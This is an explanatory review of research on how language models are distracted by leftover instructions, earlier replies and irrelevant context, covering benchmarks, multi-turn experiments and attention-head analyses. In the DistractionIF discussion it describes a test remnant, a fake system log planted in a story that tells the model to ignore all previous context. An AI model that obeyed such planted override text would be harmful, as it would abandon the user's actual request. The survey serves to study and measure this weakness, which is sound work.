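The trend comes mainly from the Qwen3 family, whose largest member, Qwen3-235B, is a mixture-of-experts model, while the 0.6B model is dense. The trend still appears without Qwen3-235B, since Qwen3-8B averages about 59 percent over the three placements, below the 0.6B model's 66 percent. But the commercial models do better, which is evidence against a general rule that more capable models are easier to distract. Training probably matters as well as size.

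The strict scoring also makes the fall look steeper, because a model must meet all five criteria to pass an item. If a model met each criterion 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 0.92⁵, or about 66 percent, of the items. At 82 percent per criterion, it would pass about 37 percent. A ten-point decline on each criterion could therefore produce almost the whole headline result. But the assumption of independence is unrealistic, because Qwen3-235B failed all five criteria on 131 items, far more than separate small slips would produce.

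Some failures may have nothing to do with the remnants. A numbered list is an ordinary way to set out names and dates, so a model could produce one whatever the manager said, and the marking scheme would still count it as a failure. If larger models use lists more often, they would lose more marks. Scores for the same texts without remnants would show how often this happens, but Su and colleagues don't report any. The reverse problem also exists. In one item, the correct reply is "2. Code Refactoring", and two of the remnants ask for a Python coding standard and for no mathematical formulas. That reply can hardly break either request, so those two criteria don't measure distraction.

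The user may also not always want the model to ignore the notes. Someone who forwards an email in which their manager asks for a numbered list, and then asks for the key facts, may well be preparing what the manager requested. Su and colleagues told Gemini to write remnants that people would "subconsciously want to follow", so some of them are reasonable by design. But one remnant is a fake system log in the middle of a story about a lighthouse keeper, with an instruction to ignore all previous context, and nobody who asks for the next paragraph of the story wants the model to follow it. A single pass rate combines both kinds of remnant, even though a model that obeyed only the manager would be much less worrying than one that obeyed the log.

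### Can training restore the boundary?

Even the 32B model favored the correct replies on average, so Su and colleagues reasoned that training could strengthen this preference. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new items, all with the task and text in the same message, using reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward replies more likely. In the version they chose, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and training compares each reply's reward with those of the others. The reward was the share of the five criteria that a reply met, so partial success counted, unlike in the test.

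| Placement of the reference text | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Same message as the task | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Earlier turn | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| User message, with the task in the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 15.5%" is in percentage points and is for text in the system prompt. The gain for text in an earlier turn was only 2.9 points, so training on single messages transferred least to the placement that most resembles an old conversation turn.

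The perplexity ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, although the pass rate for single messages rose by 12 points. For comparison, the untrained 4B model has a ratio of 1.81. This suggests the ratio is at best a rough guide to how often a model gets distracted. Scores on two general tests of instruction following, IFEval and IFBench, rose by less than a point each, so the model hadn't become worse at following instructions in general. Su and colleagues didn't test whether it still obeyed a standing rule from an earlier turn, the ability this kind of training could most easily damage.

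### Dropping a rule that still applies

*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tests whether models keep following a standing rule. The user tells the model to answer in at most five sentences from now on, chats about unrelated topics, and then asks for something that invites a long answer. In one conversation, the user ends by asking for the entire rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire, and the model writes 13 sentences. For comparison, other prompts include the rule and a question of this kind in the same message. The table shows the percentage of replies within the limit, from about 100 conversations per condition.

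| Model | Rule in the same message | Rule at the start of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 96 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 | 24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 | 54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84 | 32 |

All of these models could usually write a short answer when the rule was next to the question. Compliance didn't fall steadily as conversations got longer. Across all models, 40 percent of replies kept the rule in conversations of five turns, 15 percent at eight and 25 percent at eleven. Myung therefore blames distracting content and competing demands more than length. But the test has no version in which the final question directly follows the rule, so we can't tell whether the unrelated topics caused the failures or the final question alone was enough to override the rule. Asking for "the entire rise and fall" of an empire does suggest that the user wants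 a long answer, even if OpenAI's ranking would put the explicit rule first.

Two further tasks test whether models still act on earlier requests that no longer apply. In one, the model must choose the right tool for each request, such as a calculator or a weather service. In a typical error, the user asks about a share price and then about the weather in Paris, and the model picks the share price tool both times. GPT-4o chose correctly 99 percent of the time in these mixed conversations, but Qwen3-32B did so 47 percent of the time, down from 100 percent on single requests.

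The other task is a restaurant booking in which the user may change the date, time or number of guests. The models got the whole final booking right 85 percent of the time when users changed their minds and 86 percent when the only complication was small talk, so changed requests were barely harder to handle than small talk. A few of the failures may be errors in the answer key. One printed example gives a friend's 6 pm booking as the correct answer and the user's own 7 pm booking as the mistake, though the two columns may just have been swapped.

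Myung's test and DistractionIF would score some behaviour in opposite ways. For the earlier-turn placement, Su and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat any instruction in the history as invalid unless the user repeats it. Their example is a reminder to always answer in English from now on. By that standard, the five-sentence rule would lapse at the next message. This probably had little effect on DistractionIF's scores, because its leftover instructions are all inside the reference text. But if a chatbot followed the same principle, users could never set a standing rule.

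Larger Qwen3 models may act on more of the instructions in their context, whoever wrote them. That would explain why Qwen3-32B kept the five-sentence rule twice as often as Qwen3-8B, and why the larger Qwen3 models obeyed more of the remnants in DistractionIF. This is only a guess, since the two tests are quite different and Qwen3-4B kept the rule slightly more often than Qwen3-8B. If it is right, making a model more obedient to old instructions would help it follow standing rules but also make it obey more instructions in pasted text, unless it learned to tell the two apart.

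### When the newest message is the distraction

Always giving priority to the latest message wouldn't solve the problem, because a business that runs a chatbot may restrict what it talks about. OpenAI's ranking puts the developer's instructions above the user's, so a later off-topic request doesn't cancel the restriction. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA built a test for this in *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024). They call the off-topic message a "distractor", though the model still has to read it in order to decline it.

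In one example, an assistant that may only book flights has just confirmed a trip to Miami. The user then asks for a good book, or for the best beaches near Miami. The beach question is harder to recognize as off-topic because it follows naturally from the booking. In an ordinary chat, the link to Miami would suggest that the earlier turn still mattered, but here it leads the model away from its task.

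The models of the time often engaged with off-topic messages. GPT-4-Turbo declined 74 percent of those that GPT-4 had generated, but only 52.5 percent of those that human experts wrote for 20 banking conversations. For Mixtral, an open model, the rate fell from 47.3 to 5 percent. The human messages tended to be closer in meaning to the turn before them, which fits the explanation about beaches. Some of the failures may come from the scoring, which looked for phrases such as "I am sorry" and might have missed replies that steered the user back to banking in other words.

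## Do a model's own earlier replies lead it astray?

In one real chat log, a user asked for Python code to plot a dataset with UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map. Two turns later, the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", naming another method for the same job. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rewrote the function for t-SNE but kept a setting from the UMAP code, the Jaccard distance, which measures how much two rows of data differ. When researchers removed the earlier replies and ran the request again, the new code did not include that setting.

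Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, give this as an example of context pollution, in which errors, assumptions or style from a model's earlier replies reappear where they don't belong. They call the Jaccard distance setting a bug because, they say, the standard t-SNE solver in the scikit-learn library can't use it. That may be wrong, since the library's t-SNE function lets programmers choose a distance, and Jaccard distance suits yes-or-no data like this user's. Someone who changes the plotting method usually wants the rest of the code to stay the same, so it can be hard to tell pollution from ordinary continuity.

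In another of their cases, a clearer one, GPT-5.2 wrote Android chart code that imported packages from addresses that don't exist. The user said the code was wrong and pasted in the correct usage. GPT-5.2 answered "You're right" and changed the function names, but it kept the made-up addresses. Without its earlier replies in the conversation, it got the addresses right.

### Answering with less of the history

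Huang and colleagues tested whether models need their own earlier replies. They took 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) answered every user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each of four shorter versions. GPT-5 then compared each shorter-history answer with the full-history answer for quality and staying on topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with the shorter history as with the full one.

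| Earlier turns the model could read | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with each reply cut to one sentence | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| None | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a generous standard here, since it allows a gap of up to ten points between the error ranges of the two win rates. But one-sentence summaries often beat the full replies, and they made new replies about a quarter shorter. In one conversation, a user asked for code to process a table, and later for a new function that works on plain text. With the full history, the model reused its old code and never wrote the new function. When summaries replaced its earlier replies, it wrote the function, and its reply was a quarter as long.

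Some of this advantage may come from a limit on reply length. Qwen3-4B could write only 1,024 tokens per answer, including its reasoning, and GPT-5 flagged some of Qwen3-4B's answers for stopping in the middle of a calculation. If a history leads to shorter answers, more of them finish within the limit. GPT-5.2 did not have a limit this tight, so its results are easier to interpret.

The old replies in this experiment also came from the chatbots in the original logs, not from the models being tested. In a follow-up that used each model's own replies, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better when placeholders replaced those replies, but Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with their own replies.

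Models can manage with less history partly because many requests don't depend on it. GPT-5 classified 36.4 percent of the later user messages as self-contained, such as "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film". Another 30.5 percent gave concrete feedback on a reply ("Use Python instead of Java"), and 33.1 percent referred back without giving concrete feedback ("Reflect on your response"). On the self-contained requests, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did about equally well with and without the old replies, which helped them mainly on follow-ups. So, at least for these two models, old replies didn't do most of their harm when the user changed the subject.

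Huang and colleagues then built a filter that decides at each turn whether to keep the replies or put placeholders in their place. They trained a simple classifier on GPT-5's verdicts to estimate the probability P that the full history would give the better answer. The filter subtracts a penalty for length:

Sᵢ = Pᵢ − λ × (lᵢ / l̄)

where lᵢ is the number of tokens in the replies before turn i, l̄ is the average of that number over all turns, and λ sets how much the cost matters. The filter keeps the replies if Sᵢ reaches a chosen threshold. With λ at 0.1, for example, replies of twice the average length lower the score by 0.2.

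At one setting, the filter kept over 99 percent of the full history's performance while using 87 percent of the tokens, a modest reduction. The classifier behind the filter is weak. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right, was 0.61 out of 1, and none of its features was a statistically significant predictor on its own. The message's wording and the history evidently predict only a little about whether old replies will help.

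### Counting polluted replies

To estimate how common context pollution is, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 of them, or 14.3 percent. Pollution turned up at least once in 59 of the conversations. The team distinguishes five types:

| Type | What carries over from an earlier reply | Replies |
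|---|---|---|
| Intent override | Its story, assumptions or task, despite a new instruction | 39 |
| Code carryover | Wrong code, or syntax from a language the user has dropped | 30 |
| Factual hallucination carryover | A false statement | 27 |
| Reasoning trace carryover | Long-winded reasoning or habits of style | 6 |
| Formula carryover | A formula that is wrong or doesn't apply | 1 |

(The counts add up to 103, so one flagged reply is missing from the breakdown.)

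The paper also gives examples from other models. A Qwen3 model listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, though neither has one, and repeated the mistake when the user asked for an abstract of a different text. Qwen3-4B planned a piece of software in a string of about 30 notes beginning with "Also", and two turns later its reasoning contained more than 50 such notes.

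The count of 104 is a rough estimate. Huang and colleagues checked only some of the flagged replies by hand, and the cause of an error isn't always visible. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 credited a paper on a car scrappage scheme to the wrong economists. The team thinks it likely that an earlier reply had drawn on work by those economists, but the model could have made the same mistake in a new chat.

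To test whether the problem comes from the content of earlier replies or just from the extra text, the team took the 96 flagged replies of the three most common types and replaced every earlier reply in those conversations with filler of the same length. The filler was random Python code for the code cases and Wikipedia passages for the rest. GPT-5.2 answered again, and Claude Haiku found no pollution in any of the 96 new replies.

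This suggests that the content of the replies matters more than their length. But the result was almost inevitable, because an error can't carry over from a reply that has been removed. If GPT-5.2 had made the same factual mistake again on its own, there would have been no earlier mistake for Claude Haiku to link it to. The test also didn't include a second run with the original replies. Some of the 96 problems would probably have disappeared there too, since GPT-5.2 doesn't always give the same answer and Claude Haiku doesn't always judge correctly.

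The test also doesn't show that filler is harmless, because Claude Haiku checked the answers for pollution but didn't grade their quality. In one answer, GPT-5.2 apologised unprompted for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text", so the filler did change that answer. Huang and colleagues take the apology as a hint that models give special weight to text in their own turns. One apology is weak evidence for that, but a researcher could test it by moving an earlier reply into a user message and checking whether its errors still spread.

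### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Old replies are most likely to be wrong when the model wrote them before it had the facts. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* using sharded conversations, in which a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece. A school maths problem might begin "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Over the next messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model needs all three facts to work out that the answer is five hours.

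The team split 600 tasks this way, including programming, database queries, maths and summaries, and ran each one ten times on 15 models. Every model did worse than when it received the whole task in one message, losing on average 39 percent of the one-message score. Models kept 95.1 percent of their original score when the team put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, so rewording the task wasn't the cause.

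Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each task, Laban and colleagues compared a good run (the 90th percentile of the ten scores) with a bad one (the 10th percentile). The good runs scored only 16 percent lower in sharded conversations, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a gap of about 30 points remained even after the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how both the model and the simulated user pick tokens.

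In a sharded conversation, unlike in the soup and tax example, the user never changes the subject, and every user message matters for the final answer. Only the model's earlier mistakes should not affect that answer.

### Missing facts, early guesses and carry-over

Missing information explains a model's wrong first answer but not its wrong last answer, because the user has revealed everything by then. The model might overlook some of the pieces because they are scattered over several messages. Laban and colleagues tested this by ending sharded conversations with a message that listed all the pieces again.

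| Model | List alone | Sharded conversation | Sharded, then the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

The restatement recovered about half of the loss, so scattered information probably caused a good part of it. But GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the list alone, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, which suggests distraction rather than forgetting. The user's earlier messages agreed with the list, so the interference most likely came from the models' own earlier replies.

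Early guessing seems to make this worse. In the programming and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. (In the other four tasks, models nearly always attempted an answer at once, so this comparison wasn't possible.) We can't attribute all of this difference to early guessing, because the experiment didn't control when models answered. They may have waited on tasks where the missing information was obvious, and those tasks may also have been easier.

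The measurement may also exaggerate the difference. A sharded conversation ends as soon as the model gives a correct answer. If the team measured progress against the turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt always came at the end of its conversation and counted as late. That would raise the late group's score whether or not waiting helped. A fairer experiment would have the same model answer at once on some tasks and wait on others, chosen at random.

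An early guess can lead to a wrong final answer when the model carries it over into later replies. In one of Huang and colleagues' maths tasks, a user wants to know how much John earns from a tree, and first says that the tree is 80 feet tall. Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder ten inches across and calculated its volume. The user then explained that John uses 80 percent of the tree, cuts it into 4-foot logs, gets 5 planks from each log and sells them for $1.20 each. Of the tree's dimensions, only the height matters, and the answer is $96. But Qwen3-4B kept converting its invented volume into logs and planks, and answered $97.80. With its earlier replies blanked out, it got $96. Across 103 such problems, blanking out the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

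Old attempts also affect answers that turn out right. Laban and colleagues found that correct programs from sharded conversations were 27 percent longer than correct programs written in a single turn. They suggest that models add new requirements to their old attempts and fail to remove assumptions that no longer hold.

The loss seems to disappear when early work can't go wrong in this way. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither did worse than when it got the whole document at once. A translation of the first two sentences usually stays correct when the next two arrive, so the model can safely build on it.

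### Is guessing early a mistake?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that when details are missing, it is reasonable for a model to assume what a typical user would want and offer a provisional answer, because training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies. They attribute the failure to a misunderstanding between user and model. People express themselves in fragments, and the model treats a fragment as confirmation of its assumptions when the user may have meant to correct them.

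They split the model's task into two parts. Let C be the conversation so far, I the user's real intention and R the reply:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

where the sum runs over all possible intentions. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a clear request, and the second is its ability to work out what the request is. Liu and colleagues think that the second factor causes the loss, and that larger models can't fix it because the conversation lacks the necessary information. In support, they point out that strong and weak models in the 2025 study kept about the same share of their one-message scores. (They describe this as a loss of about 60 percent, but 60 percent is roughly the share that the models kept.)

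Their own tests show that the problem persists in newer models. GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7 when given the full task and 48.5 in sharded conversations, although the four full-task scores printed for it average only 91.1. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers, fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

They propose a "Mediator", a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The answering model sees only that request. The Mediator follows guidelines that another model wrote after comparing a few failed conversations with the full versions of the same tasks. The Mediator raised average scores by 20 to 24 points, while a memory system that retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 2.9 points.

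These gains don't show whether misread intentions are to blame, because the Mediator also hides all the earlier replies from the answering model and has a guideline to ignore them when it collects the facts. The improvement could come from a clearer request, the missing replies, or both. A better test would give the answering model the rewritten request at the end of the old conversation. Laban and colleagues' restatement test comes close to this, and it left a loss of 14 to 18 points.

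The argument about missing information applies to the early turns of a sharded conversation, but by the final turn the user has supplied every detail, and models do well when given the same details in one list. Liu and colleagues' stronger point is that the simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption. A real user who read that John's tree was ten inches across might well say that nobody had mentioned its width.

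A provisional answer can be useful if the model drops it when new facts arrive. Training for helpfulness may explain why Qwen3-4B offered a volume for the tree, but repeating that volume four turns later didn't help the user. Liu and colleagues argue for the link to training but didn't test it, for example by comparing versions of a model trained with different rewards.

### Replaying a conversation with blank replies

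If old replies cause most of the loss, removing them should recover most of the lost score. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (September 2026) tested this on the same collection of sharded tasks. They recorded sharded conversations with five models and replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged." They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model generate only its final answer again.

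When the task arrived in pieces, the five models' scores had dropped by between 13.7 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 22.4 points (Qwen3-14B) on a scale of 0 to 100. Blanking out the models' own earlier replies raised the average score by 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7, with a 95 percent range of 1.3 to 4.1. This gain is about a seventh of the average loss.

The 2.7 points is a net figure, so it doesn't show that old replies cause only a seventh of the harm. Blanking the replies raised scores by 22.3 points in tasks where the model has to call software functions, but lowered them by 13.3 points in programming, probably because earlier replies in a programming task contain drafts that the model can build on. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points, while the other four models gained.

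In the four kinds of task with right and wrong answers, blanking out the model's replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance. To test this, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done worse than when given the full task, and had it write the final answer again with its old replies left in. The answers written with blank replies still scored 35.8 points higher than these. So in conversations that have already gone wrong, old replies can make the final answer much worse.

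The study also improves on Huang and colleagues' filler test by scoring the answers. In 264 of the conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged." until each blank reply had as many words as the original. Scores rose by 6.8 points with these long blanks and by 6.9 with the short ones. Length therefore made almost no difference for text with so little content, but Wikipedia passages on other subjects might do more harm.

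### Which replies do the damage?

Li and colleagues next chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with the full task. In a procedure they call "Turn Surgery", they replaced each earlier reply, one at a time, with "Acknowledged." After each replacement, they replayed the user's later messages and let the model write all its later replies again.

In 63.7 percent of the conversations, blanking out at least one of the replies improved the final score. But the researchers made about six attempts per conversation, so each conversation had several chances to improve by luck. If a failed conversation had a one in ten chance of succeeding on any rerun, six reruns would produce at least one success 47 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). In the tasks with right and wrong answers, the actual figure was 48.4 percent, so luck alone could produce a result of this size.

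Comparing the edited conversations with unedited reruns gives a more trustworthy estimate. In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, blanking out a single reply raised the score by 8.5 points more than rerunning the same stretch with the reply intact (95 percent range 2.7 to 15.4). Single replies do seem to matter, but most edits (127 of 219) made no difference to the score, while 57 helped and 35 hurt.

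The benefit of removing a reply was almost unrelated to its distance from the final question, though it was slightly larger for replies near the start. A chatbot therefore couldn't solve the problem by always dropping its first or latest reply. Li and colleagues could identify the harmful replies only by rerunning the conversation and checking the score, which isn't possible in a live chat, where nobody knows the right answer yet.

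### When the evidence stays in view

In November 2026, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues ran a similar study with video, *The Cost of Conversation*. A user asks, for example, "Which object in this video am I thinking of?" and then gives clues such as "It collides with something blue." All 24 frames of the video stay in the context window, so the model can always check an early guess against them. Even so, across 18 models, accuracy averaged 75.2 percent of its one-message level when the clues came one at a time and 97.0 percent of that level when they came together in a list.

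The team then deleted the earlier replies and had six models answer the last message again. Accuracy rose in all six, by between 2.4 and 12.1 points. GPT-4.1, the only one of the six that isn't open, gained 5.6. For four of the models, the results also show how much of the loss the deletion recovered:

| Model | One clue at a time | Same, with replies deleted | Everything in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
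| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 50.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 31.3 |

Deleting the replies recovered between two thirds and five sixths of the loss for the first three models, but only about a quarter for LLaVA-Video-7B. The rest of the loss presumably comes from spreading the clues over several user messages.

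These shares are much larger than the one-seventh that Li and colleagues found, perhaps because the tasks differ. Deleting early guesses about which object the user has in mind removes mostly harmful text, since those guesses are of little use once more clues arrive. But an early draft of a program often contains code that the final version needs, so deleting it removes useful text too.

The replacement text may also matter. When Suresh and colleagues replaced the replies with "Noted." instead of deleting them, four of the six models improved, but the accuracy of Kimi-VL-A3B fell from 20.8 to 7.9 percent. It answered "Noted." to 2,126 of the 3,218 final questions, apparently copying its supposed earlier replies. Some of DeepSeek's loss in the September study could have the same cause, since its old replies all read "Acknowledged."

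Suresh and colleagues also planted a wrong guess in the earlier replies. This lowered accuracy by 28.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 2.2 for GPT-4.1, so models differ greatly in how strongly they stick to an answer from their own earlier turns. The 28.9-point drop probably overstates the effect in ordinary use, because the planted guess stayed the same throughout the conversation and real guesses often change.

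Finally, the team tested how much the answers depended on the video. They greyed out either the frames that showed the relevant events or the same number of other frames. When seven models got all the clues in one message, greying out the relevant frames lowered scores by 15.0 points more than greying out the others. The difference shrank to 5.7 points when the clues came one at a time over a conversation, and rose again to 13.7 when the team deleted the models' earlier replies. The models made less use of the video when their earlier guesses were in the context window, even though every frame they needed was still there.

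## Why does irrelevant text pull on the answer inside the model?

Language models tend to give a higher score to any token that has already appeared in their context, whether or not it is relevant to the question. This tendency, called contextual entrainment, can make a word a hundred times more likely, but most irrelevant words start from such a low probability that they still don't become the model's first choice. Experiments on the inner workings of small open models suggest that irrelevant text can also weaken the support for the right answer and lead a model to apply a true fact to the wrong thing.

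### A word gains by having appeared

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "Greece is located on the continent of", and the model confidently completed it with "Europe". Putting the true but irrelevant sentence "Japan is in Asia." in front made "Asia" much more likely as the next word. Even the single word "Asia." was enough to distract the model.

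The team repeated this with thousands of facts and four types of context. The table shows an example of each for the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are".

| Type of context | Text before the question | Word that gains |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
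| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The word from the context became more probable in every condition, in all five models tested (GPT-2 XL and four Llama models). These words typically started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context raised it by a factor of 10 to 100. The random word is the most informative case, because no fact or rule of grammar makes "Promotion" a better description of a mango.

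Meaning still affects the size of the pull. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". Related sentences can also help. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russians speaking Russian, its top choices included "Spanish". Across all the relations tested, a related sentence raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.39 to 0.47, even though it also made the distracting word more likely.

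### When does the pull change the answer?

In the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for chat, an irrelevant sentence raised the logit of its distracting word by 4.6 on average. If the other logits stay the same, raising a token's logit by Δ multiplies its odds by e^Δ:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^Δ × p / (1 − p)

where p is the token's probability before the rise and p′ its probability afterwards. Since e^4.6 is about 100, a token with a probability of 0.0001 reaches only about 0.01. It is a hundred times more likely than before, and the model will still pick something else 99 percent of the time.

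The distractor becomes the first choice only if its logit rises by more than the gap between it and the leading token. For Llama-3.1-8B without chat training, the right answer's logit was on average 13.6 higher than the irrelevant word's. The irrelevant sentence cut this gap to 7.5, which still makes the right answer about 1,800 times as probable. The gap was much smaller when the question was about the inside colour of a fruit and the context gave another fruit's colour. It fell from 2.4 to 1.0, so the right colour went from about 11 times as probable as the wrong one to less than three times.

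Entrainment should therefore change answers mainly when the distractor was already almost as likely as the answer the model would otherwise give. This would help explain why related errors did much more damage than unrelated text in the conversations Chen and colleagues tested. It also fits the finding that unrelated history tends to lower scores mainly on hard questions.

### Copying with and without a match

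Induction heads also make a model repeat earlier text, but only when the current token has appeared before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by two properties. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it raises that token's logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to "sat", which followed the first "cat", and makes the model more likely to predict "sat" next.

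In the simplest case, this takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token's predecessor into that token, so "sat" carries a record that "cat" came before it. The second uses that record to find "sat" when the current token is "cat". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training, so it helps the model pick up patterns from examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most of this ability.

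Later experiments support a causal role for induction heads, at least in small models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off these heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on made-up token sequences, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. The feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately after attention, also matters. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), switching it off did at least as much damage as switching off the strongest induction head in the same layer.

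Niu and colleagues present entrainment as a different phenomenon because it needs no earlier match. For example, nothing in the mango question repeats the text around "Promotion". The distinction is less clear for their related sentences, because "bananas are" closely resembles "They are", and Olsson and colleagues think induction heads can also match patterns that are only similar.

The two kinds of copying may share heads. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested heads that copy words from the context by removing the earlier match from the prompt. The heads still copied, but less strongly. So "induction" and "entrainment" describe two behaviours, and one head can contribute to both.

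### Searching for the heads responsible

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, far too many to test every combination. Niu and colleagues used a method called differentiable masking, which gives each head an on-off switch and learns the settings. Each switch has an adjustable number. The method adds random noise to it, and the result determines whether the head is on or off. A plain on-off switch would give no clue about which way to adjust the number, so the method computes each adjustment as if the switch were a smooth dial. Over many rounds, it tries to minimise

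loss = z(distractor) − z(correct) + λ × share of heads switched off

where z is a logit and λ sets the penalty for each head switched off. The first two terms favour a large lead for the right answer, and the last keeps the set of heads small.

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5 percent of the total. In one example, the context falsely gave Moscow as the capital of Germany, and the question was about Nigeria's capital. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the possible next tokens, but fell to 53rd and 68th when the 36 heads were turned off. Across all the capital questions, the distracting word's average rank was about 1,757 without any context, 38 with the context, and 1,290 with the context and the heads turned off.

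The right capital ranked first throughout, so entrainment hadn't changed the model's first choice on these questions. Switching off the heads more than undid the distraction. The right answer's average lead was 10.8 without context and 7.7 with it, but 13.2 with the heads off. This is unsurprising because the search rewards the largest possible lead, rather than a return to its level without context.

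After the removal, the model's scores on spelling correction and translation also fell by up to about three points. On other kinds of facts, the share of questions where the right answer came first hardly changed on average (53 percent before, 52 percent after), but some kinds changed a lot. For the country a landmark is in, it fell from 72 to 54.5 percent. Niu and colleagues consider this measure unstable because some questions have several good answers, so they prefer to count an answer as correct if it is among the top three. That objection is weak for landmarks, since most are in only one country. The top-three scores also look doubtful, because the printed score after removal is identical to the top-ten score for all 15 kinds of fact, which suggests a copying error in the table.

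The search found different heads for different kinds of fact, between 30 and 110 each, or about 3 to 11 percent of the model's heads. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the relation. But their results could be read differently, because switching off the capital-city heads also reduced entrainment for every other relation. Zheng and Shi (2026) followed up with 19 relations in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They ran one search on a mixture of all the relations and compared its top 80 heads with the top 80 from a separate search on each relation. The mixed set worked slightly better on average, and 75 of its 80 heads also appeared in at least one of the separate sets. Heads that the separate searches rarely selected had almost no effect.

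The mixed set also did less damage to ordinary recall of facts. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation finds heads the model needs to answer that kind of question, while a mixed search tends to find heads that matter for copying in general. They used only fixed sentence templates and one-token answers, and counted only cases where the distractor had clearly reduced the right answer's lead.

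### The right answer can lose support too

Entrainment explains why a distracting word's logit rises, but not why the right answer's logit often falls. In Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer's logit fell by 1.2 on average after an irrelevant sentence. Competition between tokens can't cause this drop, because it affects only probabilities.

In one example from Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. They identified "intrusion heads", attention heads that attend to the added sentence and contribute less to the right answer when it is present. When a head attends to the added sentence, less of its attention remains for "capital" and "Germany", so the part of its output that supports "Berlin" shrinks. The part that comes from the added sentence promotes related words but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin".

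On this account, a lentil recipe could lower the score of the right tax figure without raising that of any particular wrong one. The process also seems largely separate from entrainment, since none of the 20 strongest intrusion heads were entrainment heads.

The team then stopped about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1 percent of the total, from drawing on the added text. In four tests where distracting material had lowered accuracy, this recovered 57 percent of the loss on average. The team had chosen the heads using simple factual questions and didn't adjust them for the new tests, so the recovery is less likely to be due to a lucky choice of heads. However, the method can't judge relevance, so someone has to mark which text the heads should ignore.

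### From single words to whole sentences

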